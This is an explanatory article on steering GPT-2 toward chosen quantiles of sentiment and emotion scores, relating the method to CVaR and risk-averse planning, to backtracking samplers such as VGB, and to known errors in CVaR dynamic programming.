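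Avoiding the lowest 10% is mathematically the same as targeting the upper 90%. Gagne and Dayan generated positive text with α at 0.5, which is equivalent to avoiding the most negative half. So they have tested the rule, but not on small tails or toxicity scores, where avoidance would be most useful.

Einbinder and colleagues instead use a cut-off to avoid unsafe text. They remove every word after which the probability of a safe ending is below a chosen level and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. With a cut-off of 0.8, the example would lose C, and the probabilities of A and B would become 0.625 and 0.375. Removing C also discards the 70% of its endings that were acceptable. Weighting by one minus the share of unacceptable endings would keep those endings in their original proportions.

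The advantage of a cut-off is that it leaves many sentences completely unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often it interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. If the cut-off is c and a proportion p of the base model's responses to a prompt are safe, the limit is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

When p is 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 affects at most 11% of safe responses, and a cut-off of 0.8 affects at most 44%. These limits are guaranteed only if the predictions are perfect, so for learned predictions the cut-off is set using a separate sample of safe responses.

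To aim at a band between two quantiles, the weight would be the share below the upper one minus the share below the lower one. Gagne and Dayan did not test this extension. Suppose that the shares of A, B and C below the prompt's 30% quantile are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.57. Subtracting their shares below the 10% quantile gives the weights for the band from 10% to 30%:

| Word | Weight for lowest 10% | New probability | Weight for 10–30% band | New probability |
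|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A is now the most likely word, because many of its endings are mildly negative, though few are extreme. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. A band would probably need more accurate predictions than a tail, since each weight is the difference between two estimates and contains the errors of both. The method also could not place a narrow band precisely with predicted quantiles ten percentage points apart.

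### Why the threshold stays fixed

With a fixed threshold, the strength of the steering changes as the sentence develops. After C, 30% of the possible endings are in the tail, so the next word's probability can rise by a factor of at most 3.3. After A, only 2% are, so the factor can reach 50. If every possible ending is already below the threshold, all the weights are 1 and GPT-2 finishes the sentence without steering.

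Recomputing the threshold at every word, using the 10% quantile of the current prefix, would be too strict after C, where only a third of the endings in the prompt's tail would still qualify, and too lenient after A, where four fifths of the qualifying endings would be outside the prompt's tail. The shares would no longer cancel, because each would refer to a different threshold. The KL divergence could also grow by up to ln(1/α) at every word, instead of being limited to ln(1/α) for the whole sentence. For 15 words with α at 0.10, the limit would be about 35 nats instead of 2.3.

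The same problem occurs when people plan a series of risky choices. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a decision with a 90% chance of paying 2 and a 10% chance of leading to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 10% chance of −2 and a 90% chance of 1. Someone who wants the best average in the worst 10% of cases should plan to take the gamble, because those cases are the ones that reach the second choice, where the gamble averages 0.7. But if they reach the second choice and again consider only the worst 10% of outcomes, they value the gamble at −2 and take the certain 0 instead.

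To keep to the plan, they must raise α from 0.1 to 1 when they reach the second choice, just as the share rises when a sentence moves into the tail. Good luck lowers α instead. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan simulated a traveller passing a lava pit whose plan was fixed from the start in this way. After the traveller survived the early part of the route, α fell and the traveller kept further from the pit. Similarly, when the sampler happens to choose A, the share falls to 0.02 and the steering becomes stronger for the rest of the sentence.

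## How well did the steering work, and what happens when the predictions are wrong?

Gagne and Dayan tested the method on five prompts: "I", "My kids", "I think this is", "This week is really busy," and "Yesterday I went to school and". GPT-2 large generated 500 sentences per setting, pooled across the five prompts. For valence, they set α to 1 (no steering), 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, and steered in both directions. For determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety, they steered only toward the upper 5%.

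Most of the valence sentences landed beyond the target quantile, and a lower α produced more extreme text. At every steered setting, a small share missed the target, though perfect predictions would have produced no misses. Gagne and Dayan show these results as histograms without percentages, so the exact miss rate is unknown. The histograms also combine five prompts with different thresholds, so they don't show how often a sentence met the threshold for its own prompt.

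The effect is easiest to see for a prompt that usually has mild endings. After "This week is really busy," the most negative unsteered sentence continued "there will be no time to blog in the next few days" and scored −0.76. With α at 0.05, the six most negative sentences scored between −0.97 and −0.94. One of them included "it's been raining so much and the roads are also awful". The theory predicts scores this low. If the 500 sentences were divided equally among the prompts, GPT-2 wrote 100 for this one, and 100 sentences from the lowest 5% are equivalent to the lowest 100 of 2,000 unsteered ones.

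For the other prompts, steering could do little to make the scores more extreme. With α at 0.05, "My kids are the worst, they're so mean and nasty" scored −0.98, the same as the lowest unsteered sentence about "my kids". At the positive end, the six best sentences for every prompt scored 0.99 with α at 0.05, including "I love this series! I have so much fun reading it." Unsteered GPT-2 had also reached 0.99 at least once for every prompt, so steering mainly made such scores more common.

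Steering raised scores for the four emotions well above those of unsteered text, but Gagne and Dayan describe the targeting as imperfect. The results depended heavily on the prompt. After "This week is really busy," the six most anxious sentences scored between 0.86 and 0.90, while the six most admiring scored between 0.19 and 0.73. A score of 0.19 could still be in the prompt's upper 5%, because GPT-2 rarely follows those words with admiration. Some successes were subtle, such as an annoyance sentence about going to school that continued "got stuck in the school bus for an hour and a half" and scored 0.69 without naming any emotion.

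### Sentences that did not end

GPT-2 often failed to reach a full stop within the 40-token limit, even without steering. The table gives the number of unfinished sentences out of 500.

| α | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsteered) | 79 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 113 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 111 | 74 |

For the emotions, the numbers were 67 for determination, 79 for admiration, 91 for anxiety and 130 for annoyance. With samples of this size, a difference of up to about 25 could easily be due to chance. Only annoyance and the two stronger negative settings clearly made the problem worse.

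Gagne and Dayan note that models of GPT-2's size are known for repetition and run-on sentences, and that their short prompts didn't indicate how long a sentence should be. They suggest that a larger model, longer prompts or a different sampling temperature might help. The reweighting could also lengthen sentences. Ending a sentence while it is still above the threshold would miss the target, so the full stop gets a low weight and the sentence continues. Perfect steering would do this too, and it would also produce more long sentences if GPT-2's complaints tend to be longer than its other sentences.

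Gagne and Dayan did not measure fluency, and some of the steered samples read badly. One sentence about the colour pink includes "it was so heavy and so heavy and made me sick". Others contain swearing, and one insults Muslims. Valence does not distinguish between sadness, complaint and hostility, so a user who asks only for negative text may get any of them.

### What the scores can establish

Gagne and Dayan did not compare their method with any other because, they say, no earlier method had tried to predict a distribution and target chosen quantiles of it. But an obvious baseline was to generate sentences without steering and discard those that missed the threshold. This comparison would have shown how far the steered sentences differed from the true tail in both score and wording.

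The same classifier supplied the training scores and judged the results. If it wrongly scores some phrase as very negative, the quantile model learns to favour that phrase, and the evaluation then counts the result as a success. A second classifier or human raters could reveal such errors. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their method depends on the scoring model. They found that the classifier relied too much on a small set of words for some of the emotions they left out. They chose their four emotions partly because the high-scoring sentences for those emotions used varied language, so other emotions might give worse results.

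Because the score is the probability of a label, it can also rank sentences oddly. The steered sentence "I heard the music teacher talking, which was really boring" scored −0.97, slightly more negative than the −0.96 for an unsteered sentence in which the narrator "was told that my mother was dead". Controlling intensity would require a classifier trained on ratings of intensity.

Gagne and Dayan chose short prompts to keep the steered text close to the short Reddit sentences used in training. This makes the lengths more similar but does not correct for other differences between Reddit's sentences and GPT-2's. They could have checked the predicted quantiles for each prompt against the roughly 100 unsteered sentences they already had for it. The check would have been rough, since about five sentences should fall below a correct 5% quantile but anything from one to nine would be unsurprising.

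The lack of any quantile below 5% also limits accuracy when α is 0.05. Gagne and Dayan call the work a proof of principle and expect better results from larger models. The samples support that description, since they show that the predictions can push text strongly in the intended direction, but not how accurately the output matches the intended tail.

### How small errors multiply

When the predictions are correct, the shares for intermediate prefixes cancel over the sentence, but errors can prevent this. For example, if 30% of a prefix's endings fall below the threshold but the network predicts 36%, the sampler will choose this prefix up to 20% too often. If the predictions for the next words are correct, they average 0.30, so the rescaling divides by 0.30 instead of 0.36. The excess therefore stays in the sentence's probability, and later errors multiply it.

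Let ĥ be the predicted share for a prefix and z the average of the predictions for its possible next words, weighted by their base probabilities. Each intermediate prefix multiplies the sentence's probability by a factor of ĥ/z. If the predictions are consistent, ĥ equals z and the factor is 1. A 15-word sentence has 14 of these factors, so if each is 1.1, their product is about 3.8. For a 100-word text, the product is about 12,500. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so this is a bad case, but a network with a systematic bias could come close to it.

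Rohatgi and colleagues prove that modest errors can ruin plain word-by-word reweighting. They call any network that scores unfinished text, such as the quantile model, a process verifier. Their first proof uses a model that writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c* and must avoid *c*. Correct steering would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the predictions are 10% too high after an *a* but otherwise correct, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time.

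Every string follows the rule, but the strings come from the wrong distribution. The total variation distance measures this error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example it is about 0.07 for strings of 15 letters, 0.19 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length until it levels off.

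In their second example, the predictor is correct but one step late. A model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the target favours strings with more 1s. After each digit, the predictor returns the right value for the text without that digit. Its predictions are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but 0 and 1 always get the same weight, so the output is unsteered. A quantile model would fail in the same way if its predictions changed in response to "mistake" only at the following word.

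The main problem is that predictions for different prefixes can disagree. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if ĥ always equals z, errors do not build up with length. Without this property, their upper limit on the error grows in proportion to length. The quantile model predicts separately for each prefix, and its training does not force these predictions to agree.

Some error is also hard to avoid, because most long prefixes occur only once in the training data. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises the common practice of training every prefix on the score of the one observed ending, since the correct value is an average over all possible endings. It instead requires the predictions along a text to match the score in aggregate, which improved both the estimates and the steering.

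Low average error on ordinary text does not guarantee good steering. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a target that requires a long run of 0s followed by a secret string. The predictor is accurate during the run of 0s but gives no information about the secret. A model writing random digits almost never produces that run, so the predictor's average error is tiny. But every steered text must begin with the run, and no sampler could then find the secret from the predictions.

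Quantile targets are less vulnerable to this. In the ideal steered distribution, no prefix is more than 1/α times as common as in the base model's own text. With α at 0.05, an average error measured on GPT-2's ordinary sentences could therefore grow at most 20-fold. This limit doesn't apply to errors measured in Gagne and Dayan's calibration test, because it used sentences from Reddit, not from GPT-2.

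### Deleting words as well as adding them

The predictor that is one step late can't help choose the next digit, but it does show whether the last choice was a good one. Rohatgi and colleagues use this kind of information in an algorithm called VGB, which can delete the latest token as well as add a new one. At each step, it calculates these weights:

- For each possible next token, the weight is its base probability multiplied by the predicted share after adding it, as in plain reweighting.
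- For deleting the latest token, the weight is the predicted share for the current prefix.

The algorithm picks one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons.)

Suppose the weights for all the possible next tokens add up to 0.30. If the network's predictions are consistent, the current prefix also has a predicted share of 0.30, and the algorithm is equally likely to add a token or delete one. If the network overrates the prefix at 0.60, deletion has a weight of 0.60 against 0.30 for all the additions, so the algorithm deletes two times out of three. If the network underrates the prefix at 0.15, the algorithm deletes one time in three.

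An overrated prefix therefore attracts too many visits, but the algorithm also backs out of it more often, and in the long run these effects cancel exactly for finished texts. They cancel because the algorithm crosses each link between a prefix and a longer one equally often in both directions, in proportion to the link's weight. This weight is the base model's probability of the longer text multiplied by its predicted share. A finished sentence has only one link, back to the prefix before its last token. If the algorithm uses the sentence's real score, the link's weight is the sentence's base probability when it is in the tail and zero otherwise. Wrong predictions for unfinished prefixes slow the algorithm down but do not change how often it visits each finished sentence relative to the others.

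Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every prediction is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A run may stop on an unfinished text and need repeating, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length, but a modified version of the method brings it back to the square. They prove a weaker result for predictions that are accurate only on average over the target's own prefixes. In that case, most of the texts that should appear still get a reasonable share of the probability, but the bound on the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length.

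To use backtracking for sentiment, the sampler would have to run the classifier on each finished sentence instead of using the quantile model's last prediction. Backtracking also would not correct a wrong threshold. If the quantile model's estimate of the prompt's 5% quantile is actually the 10% quantile, the algorithm will sample from the lowest 10% of sentences instead of the lowest 5%, even if its sampling is otherwise accurate.

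### Testing the algorithm

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. Most of its training text used square brackets, so it usually failed when given 16 round ones to complete. They trained a predictor on 10,000 of its attempts and then drew 3,000 completions with each method:

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
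|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Plain reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Momentum makes the algorithm more likely to keep moving in the same direction. The last method draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest prediction. It was the most accurate, but it produced only 18 different correct answers.

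In another test, the samplers could check finished strings, so every answer was correct and only the distribution could be wrong. Over 12 difficult openings, the average error in where opening brackets appeared was 0.39 for plain reweighting and 0.25 for VGB. VGB had the lower error on all 12. With momentum, the error was about the same as for plain reweighting.

With real language, the gains were smaller or harder to measure. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, write test cases for Python code. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 but had little effect on the types of object used or the variety of answers. In a second task, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e, which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Plain reweighting could produce misspellings such as "hamburgars". Another language model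 rated VGB's sentences more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. This gain in probability grew as the required length rose from 8 to 32 tokens.

On the Python task, VGB improved accuracy when the predictor used the average of the hidden states for all the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the latest token's hidden state, as Gagne and Dayan's quantile model does. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the latest hidden state may depend too heavily on recent tokens. Adding backtracking to the quantile model might therefore bring little benefit without also changing its input.

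Backtracking also relies on the final score being right. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which a model's ordinary samples lead to the correct answer, but steering with a verifier makes the answer wrong because the verifier gives higher scores to solutions that confuse a dictionary's guide words with words of related meaning. Similarly, a sampler that perfectly matched the tail of the sentiment scores would still rank text about a boring music teacher as worse than text about a death in the family, because it relies on those scores.

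### Longer texts

Gagne and Dayan describe steering paragraphs and chapters as a relevant but difficult next step. Their quantile model was trained on no more than 32 tokens at a time, so its predictions were already untested for the last few tokens of a 40-token sentence. In a paragraph of several hundred tokens, small inconsistencies can compound many more times, and the early predictions must cover much more text. Success on single sentences is therefore weak evidence that plain reweighting would work for a page.

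Backtracking limits the damage from wrong predictions, but for quantile targets, discarding drafts that miss the target competes well with it. When α is 0.05, the discarding method needs 20 drafts on average. Ignoring constant factors, that is 300 tokens for a 15-token text, against about 225 steps of backtracking. For a 500-token text, it is 10,000 tokens against 250,000 steps. Backtracking does better when the target is rarer, as the bracket experiments show. On the opening where about one draft in 16 was correct, discarding drafts took 276 steps and VGB took 315. Where only one in 58 was correct, discarding took 981 steps and VGB took 441. For a long text in the most negative 5%, discarding drafts is likely to take less computation and be more accurate, and backtracking becomes attractive only for much smaller values of α.

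Early mistakes also take more steps to correct in longer texts, because VGB can delete only the latest token. To fix a first sentence that sets the wrong tone, the algorithm has to remove everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) avoids this by using models that fill in blanks in any order. Its algorithm can erase and rewrite a token anywhere in the text, and it repaired faulty bracket strings with far fewer moves than VGB. GPT-2 writes only from left to right, so this remedy would require a different kind of base model.

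## Why is this the mathematics of risk-averse choice?

A risk-averse person judges a gamble mainly by its bad outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures this by averaging the outcomes in the worst share α of cases. When used to produce negative text, Gagne and Dayan's method is designed to generate exactly the sentences that go into this average. If its predictions were perfect, the average final score of the steered sentences would equal the prompt's CVaR. The match also holds for single words, because the reweighting rule solves a known problem in risk-averse planning.

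### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is another name for the α quantile, which the text method uses as its threshold. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score of the sentences below that threshold. It equals the ordinary mean when α is 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0.

If the edge of the tail falls in the middle of an outcome's probability, CVaR counts only part of that outcome. Take the five equally likely endings from the earlier example, with scores of −0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The worst quarter contains all of the first ending, which has a probability of 0.20, and 0.05 of the second ending's probability. The CVaR is therefore

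(0.20 × −0.9 + 0.05 × −0.2) / 0.25 = −0.76

The CVaR depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. If the worst ending scored −0.5 instead of −0.9, the CVaR would rise to −0.44, but the VaR would stay at −0.2.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α. The quantile model could therefore estimate it directly. For the prefix "I opened the letter and felt", the five correct quantiles from 5% to 45% are −0.94, −0.92, −0.90, −0.88 and −0.86. Their average is −0.90, which is the correct CVaR for the lower half. This doesn't work when α is 0.05, because the quantile model has no outputs below the 5% quantile.

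CVaR is popular partly because it is coherent, which means that it meets four requirements for a sensible measure of risk. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains them in terms of costs:

- If one gamble costs no more than another in every scenario, it is no riskier.
- A guaranteed saving reduces the risk by the amount saved.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and the same goes for any other multiple.
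- Two gambles taken together are at most as risky as the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last requirement. Imagine two unrelated loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, the VaR of each loan is a loss of 0, because it defaults in fewer than 5% of cases. But the chance that at least one loan defaults is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is a loss of 100, which is more than the sum of 0. The CVaR is a loss of 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that banking regulation has adopted coherent measures such as CVaR as a gold standard.

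### An adversary with a limited budget

There is a second way to define CVaR, known as its dual form. Imagine an adversary who wants to make the average outcome as low as possible and can do so only by changing the probabilities. The adversary can reduce any outcome's probability to zero but can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α. The new probabilities must still sum to one. In symbols, for outcomes s with probabilities p(s) and scores z(s),

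CVaR = the lowest possible value of Σ p(s) × ξ(s) × z(s)

where every factor ξ(s) is between 0 and 1/α, and the products p(s) × ξ(s) sum to one.

With the five endings and α at 0.25, the adversary can multiply each ending's probability by at most 4. It raises the worst ending's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and gives the remaining 0.2 to the second-worst ending. The new average is 0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.2 × (−0.2), which is −0.76 again.

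The adversary can lower the average by moving probability from a higher-scoring outcome to any lower-scoring one that is still under its limit. Its best strategy is therefore to multiply the probability of everything below the α quantile by the full factor of 1/α, and the probability of everything above it by 0. The result is the ideal steered distribution p′.

The limit on each factor produces this sharp cut. The steered distribution's KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/α) nats. With a budget of ln 4 nats, an adversary limited only by total KL divergence can raise the probability of the worst of the five endings by more than a factor of 4, and leaves a little probability on all the others. Hau and colleagues describe a measure based on such an adversary, the entropic value-at-risk, which is about −0.86 in this example, lower than the CVaR of −0.76. The text method corresponds to CVaR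 because it never favours one sentence in the tail over another.

### Spending the budget one word at a time

A language model writes a sentence in steps, so the adversary has to change the probabilities at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) studies an adversary who multiplies the probability of each step in a random process by some factor. The product of the factors along any complete path can be at most 1/α. The paper proves that the worst average this adversary can cause is the CVaR of the whole process. It works with costs, so high values are bad and the signs are reversed. Because the product is limited, a large factor early on leaves less for later, and the adversary can't make the worst happen at every step.

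The earlier example with α at 0.10 fits this description. The sampler wrote the words C, E and F with factors of 3, 2 and 1.67, which multiply to 10, the whole budget.

The decomposition theorem, the main result of Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, makes it possible to work out the adversary's best strategy step by step. For text, let CVaR(x; α) be the CVaR of the end score after prefix x. The theorem becomes

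CVaR(x; α) = the lowest possible value of Σ P(w | x) × ξ(w) × CVaR(x, w; α × ξ(w))

The sum runs over the possible next words w. As before, each factor ξ(w) is between 0 and 1/α, and the new word probabilities must sum to one. The risk level changes from α to α × ξ(w) after each word because the adversary has used part of the budget. For example, a factor of 3 for the first word reduces the budget from 10 to 3.3, which raises the risk level from 0.10 to 0.30.

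The adversary's best choices in the three-word example are:

| Word | Base probability | Factor | New probability | Risk level carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The new probabilities are those the text method gives, and each word's risk level is the share of its endings that fall below the threshold.

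The adversary could choose C every time, since that needs a factor of only 5, but the average would rise. The risk level after C would be 0.50, and only 30% of C's endings are below the threshold. The adversary would therefore include C's milder endings and give up the very negative endings that follow A and B.

In general, the adversary includes each word's lowest-scoring endings up to some cut-off. If two words had different cut-offs, moving a little probability from the word with the higher cut-off to the other would lower the average. The cut-offs in the adversary's best solution are therefore all equal to the prompt's α quantile. Each word's risk level is the share of its endings below that value, and its new probability is proportional to its base probability times this share.

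Gagne and Dayan use the same share as each word's weight, so with exact quantiles their rule is the adversary's best strategy.

This identity follows from the theorem and the reweighting rule, but Gagne and Dayan claim only that their method "relates to long-run risk-sensitive choice" and describe the sampling as "a basic form of risk-'aware' control".

When the target is positive text, the adversary becomes an ally that uses the same budget to maximize the average. This corresponds to a risk-seeking attitude.

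### Causing bad outcomes and avoiding them

The adversary changes the probabilities to lower the average as far as it can. A risk-averse chooser anticipates this and picks the action with the highest average after the change, which is the action with the highest CVaR. Gagne and Dayan's sampler carries out only the adversary's part.

Rigter gives the example of choosing a treatment for a patient. An aggressive treatment may have the best result for most people but harm a few. The adversary would make those few cases more common. A risk-averse doctor would also give them extra weight, but only when comparing treatments, and might then prefer a gentler one.

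A user could be risk-averse in the same way when choosing a prompt for unsteered GPT-2. At an α of 0.05, the invented train prefix has a much higher CVaR than the letter prefix, although their means are equal, so a user who wanted to avoid very negative text would choose the train prefix. Given the letter prefix and the same α, the steered sampler would write the sentences that this user wants to avoid. Lowering α would make the sampler's text more extreme, even though it would make the user more careful.

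The chooser's problem also requires some randomness that the chooser doesn't control. Someone who could pick every word of a sentence would write the one with the best score and face no risk. In the prompt example, GPT-2 supplies the randomness. Gagne and Dayan's account of worry, in which people first dwell on bad outcomes and then plan how to avoid them, includes both roles.

### Three ways to look ahead

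When one choice leads to another, there is more than one way to apply CVaR. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan compare three:

- **Fixed CVaR** uses the same α at every stage and applies it to all the outcomes that are still possible.
- **Precommitted CVaR** applies α once, to the whole sequence as seen from the start. At later stages, α changes so that the chooser keeps considering the same set of worst cases.
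- **Nested CVaR** works backwards. It applies α to the last stage, treats the result as that stage's value, and applies α again to the stage before, until it reaches the start.

The two-stage example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* shows how they differ. The chooser has a 10% chance of reaching the second choice, which is between a certain 0 and a gamble that averages 0.7 but can lose 2. The table gives each option's value when α is 0.1, both when planning and on reaching the second choice.

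| Form | Certain 0, when planning | Gamble, when planning | Certain 0, at the second choice | Gamble, at the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −2 |
| Precommitted | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Nested | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Someone who uses CVaR at a fixed level can plan to gamble and then back out. Pflug and Pichler call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. One option looks less risky now, but the other looks less risky later, almost regardless of what happens in between. An earlier version of their work, *Time Consistency Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, reports that only the plain average and the worst case avoid the problem without changing the probabilities.

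An agent using precommitted CVaR avoids the reversal by raising α to 1 at the second choice, and one using nested CVaR avoids it by rejecting the gamble from the start.

The text method matches the precommitted form. It sets the threshold once, from the prompt, and the risk level then moves to 0.02, 0.10 or 0.30 depending on the first word. The sampler doesn't have to track the risk level separately, because it is the share of possible continuations that score below the fixed threshold. This is simpler than most planning problems because a sentence is scored only at the end. In most planning problems, rewards arrive along the way, and the planner has to adjust the threshold for those already received.

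A sampler based on fixed CVaR would recompute the threshold after every word, which causes the problems described earlier. A sampler based on nested CVaR would rank the possible next words by their nested values and sample only from the worst 10% of the probability. If C had the lowest value, every sentence would begin with C, because its base probability of 0.2 would cover that entire 10%.

Nested CVaR can be extremely pessimistic over many steps. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each of which can go either of two ways with equal probability. The worst half of the complete runs have total costs of 2 or 4, so the CVaR of the whole process at α = 0.5 is 3. The nested value is 4, because the calculation counts only the bad result at each step.

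Gagne and Dayan use a longer chain in which each stage yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. With α at 0.1, a single stage is worth −1 in all three forms. Four stages have a nested value of −4, although the chance of losing all four times is one in 10,000. The precommitted value of the four stages is about 0.88, because several losses in one run are rare and the wins usually make up for a single loss. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme risk aversion could come from seeing a problem as a long series of separate dangers, and that encouraging people to consider the whole sequence might make them less cautious.

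But nested CVaR can also be less pessimistic than precommitted CVaR. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a traveller receives a reward of 1 for surviving a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of death. With α at 0.1, the nested adversary can multiply the chance of death by 10 at each step, to 50%, so a two-step journey has a value of 0.25. The precommitted value is 0.025, because the risk level falls from 0.10 to about 0.053 after the traveller survives the first step, which lets the adversary multiply the chance of death at the second step by 19, to 95%.

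The choice of form depends on what the user cares about. The precommitted form suits a sentence with one final score because it refers to the worst share of complete sentences. Some language-model training also uses nested measures, as in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025).

### Where the theorem can mislead a planner

Chow and colleagues wanted to find the best actions as well as measure the risk of given ones. Their algorithm works backwards through a problem, using the decomposition theorem to combine later values into earlier ones. For each situation and risk level, it finds the action with the best value. They claimed that, with a fine enough grid of risk levels, this would find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the best CVaR. Several later papers built on the method.

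Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the claim is false. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and a coin toss decides between two situations. One pays 10, and the other offers a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100.

The chooser has only two simple policies, always taking the certain 0 or always gambling. The first gives 0 in half of the cases and 10 in the other half, so its CVaR is 0. With the second, the worst half consists of the 20% of all cases that give −50 and another 30% that give 10, so its CVaR is −14. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 0, but the algorithm reports 4.

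The error comes from the order of play. In the real problem, the chooser settles on a policy before the adversary changes the probabilities. In the algorithm, the adversary sets the probabilities first, and the chooser responds to the resulting risk level. Against someone who always takes the certain 0, the adversary would give the choice situation a probability of 1, and the average would be 0. In the algorithm's calculation, this would raise the risk level there to 1, and the chooser would switch to the gamble, which has a mean of 40. To avoid the switch, the adversary stops at a probability of 0.6 for the choice situation. Both actions are then worth 0 there, and the other situation contributes 0.4 × 10, or 4.

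But a real chooser acts only once and can't take both the certain 0 and the gamble. The value of 4 combines responses from two different policies, and neither policy can achieve it.

Godbout and Durand explain that this error can occur when a policy's actions depend on the risk level. To measure the policy's CVaR correctly, the calculation must use risk levels along each path that together identify the policy's true worst cases, but at those levels the policy may choose different actions from the ones being evaluated. In the counterexample, if the policy takes the certain 0, the worst half of its outcomes consists entirely of cases in the choice situation, so the risk level there has to be 1. At that level, however, the policy would gamble. Godbout and Durand also prove that when the calculated value is wrong, it is always too high, so a dangerous plan can look safer than it is.

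Godbout and Durand also show that one policy can't always serve every starting level of risk. In a three-action version of the example, people who start with an α of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 can all reach the same decision point with a current risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action. They therefore recommend training separate policies for particular risk levels.

Hau and colleagues say that planners can avoid the problem by tracking the rewards received so far instead of the current risk level. They also prove that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR, even though VaR isn't coherent. Gagne and Dayan cite Chow and colleagues' method for calculating precommitted policies, so the simulated route past the lava pit may not be exactly the best one. The two-stage gamble is unaffected because its values follow directly from the list of outcomes.

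The error doesn't affect the theorem when the policy is fixed. Hau and colleagues give a new proof for that case, and Godbout and Durand prove that there is no gap for policies that ignore the risk level. GPT-2 is a fixed policy here, since nobody is choosing actions to improve the result. It also ignores the risk level, because its own probabilities for the words after C depend only on the prefix and are the same whether the current risk level is 0.30 or 1. Steering does change with the risk level, but it is the adversary's part, and the theorem allows the adversary to depend on the risk level.

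This would change if a designer let the base model respond to the risk level, for example by switching to more cautious instructions whenever very negative endings became likely. The calculated CVaR could then be too high, so the designer would have to check it by generating complete texts and averaging the worst scores.

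## Can the method be run backwards to measure pessimism in human writing?

Steering uses a chosen α to produce text. Gagne and Dayan also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating which α most probably produced a given text. This works well on text that GPT-2 generated under steering. On Reddit posts, the estimates differed slightly on average between users with and without self-reported depression, but the difference was far too small to show which group a given person belongs to.

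The procedure feeds a sentence to GPT-2 one token at a time. For each token, it takes the probability GPT-2 gave that token and calculates what the probability would have been after reweighting at several values of α. For each α, it then adds up the logarithms of the reweighted probabilities over the sentence. The α with the highest total is the best fit, and an α of 1 means that unsteered GPT-2 fits the sentence best.

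Suppose that only 8% of the likely sentences with the same opening would score lower than this one. Perfect steering makes a sentence in the tail 1/α times as likely and every other sentence impossible, so the candidates compare as follows:

| α | Probability of the sentence, relative to unsteered GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best-fitting α is always the smallest one whose tail still contains the sentence. With exact predictions, the method therefore only ranks the finished sentence among the possible endings, and going through it word by word adds nothing. Real predictions are less exact, so the words leading to the ending also affect the result. Gagne and Dayan give two negative examples, one with a sentiment score of −0.97 and a best-fitting α of 0.10, and one with a score of −0.66 and a best-fitting α of 0.25. The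 second sentence mixes negative and positive sentiment, and its positive part is too unlikely when α is 0.10 or less.

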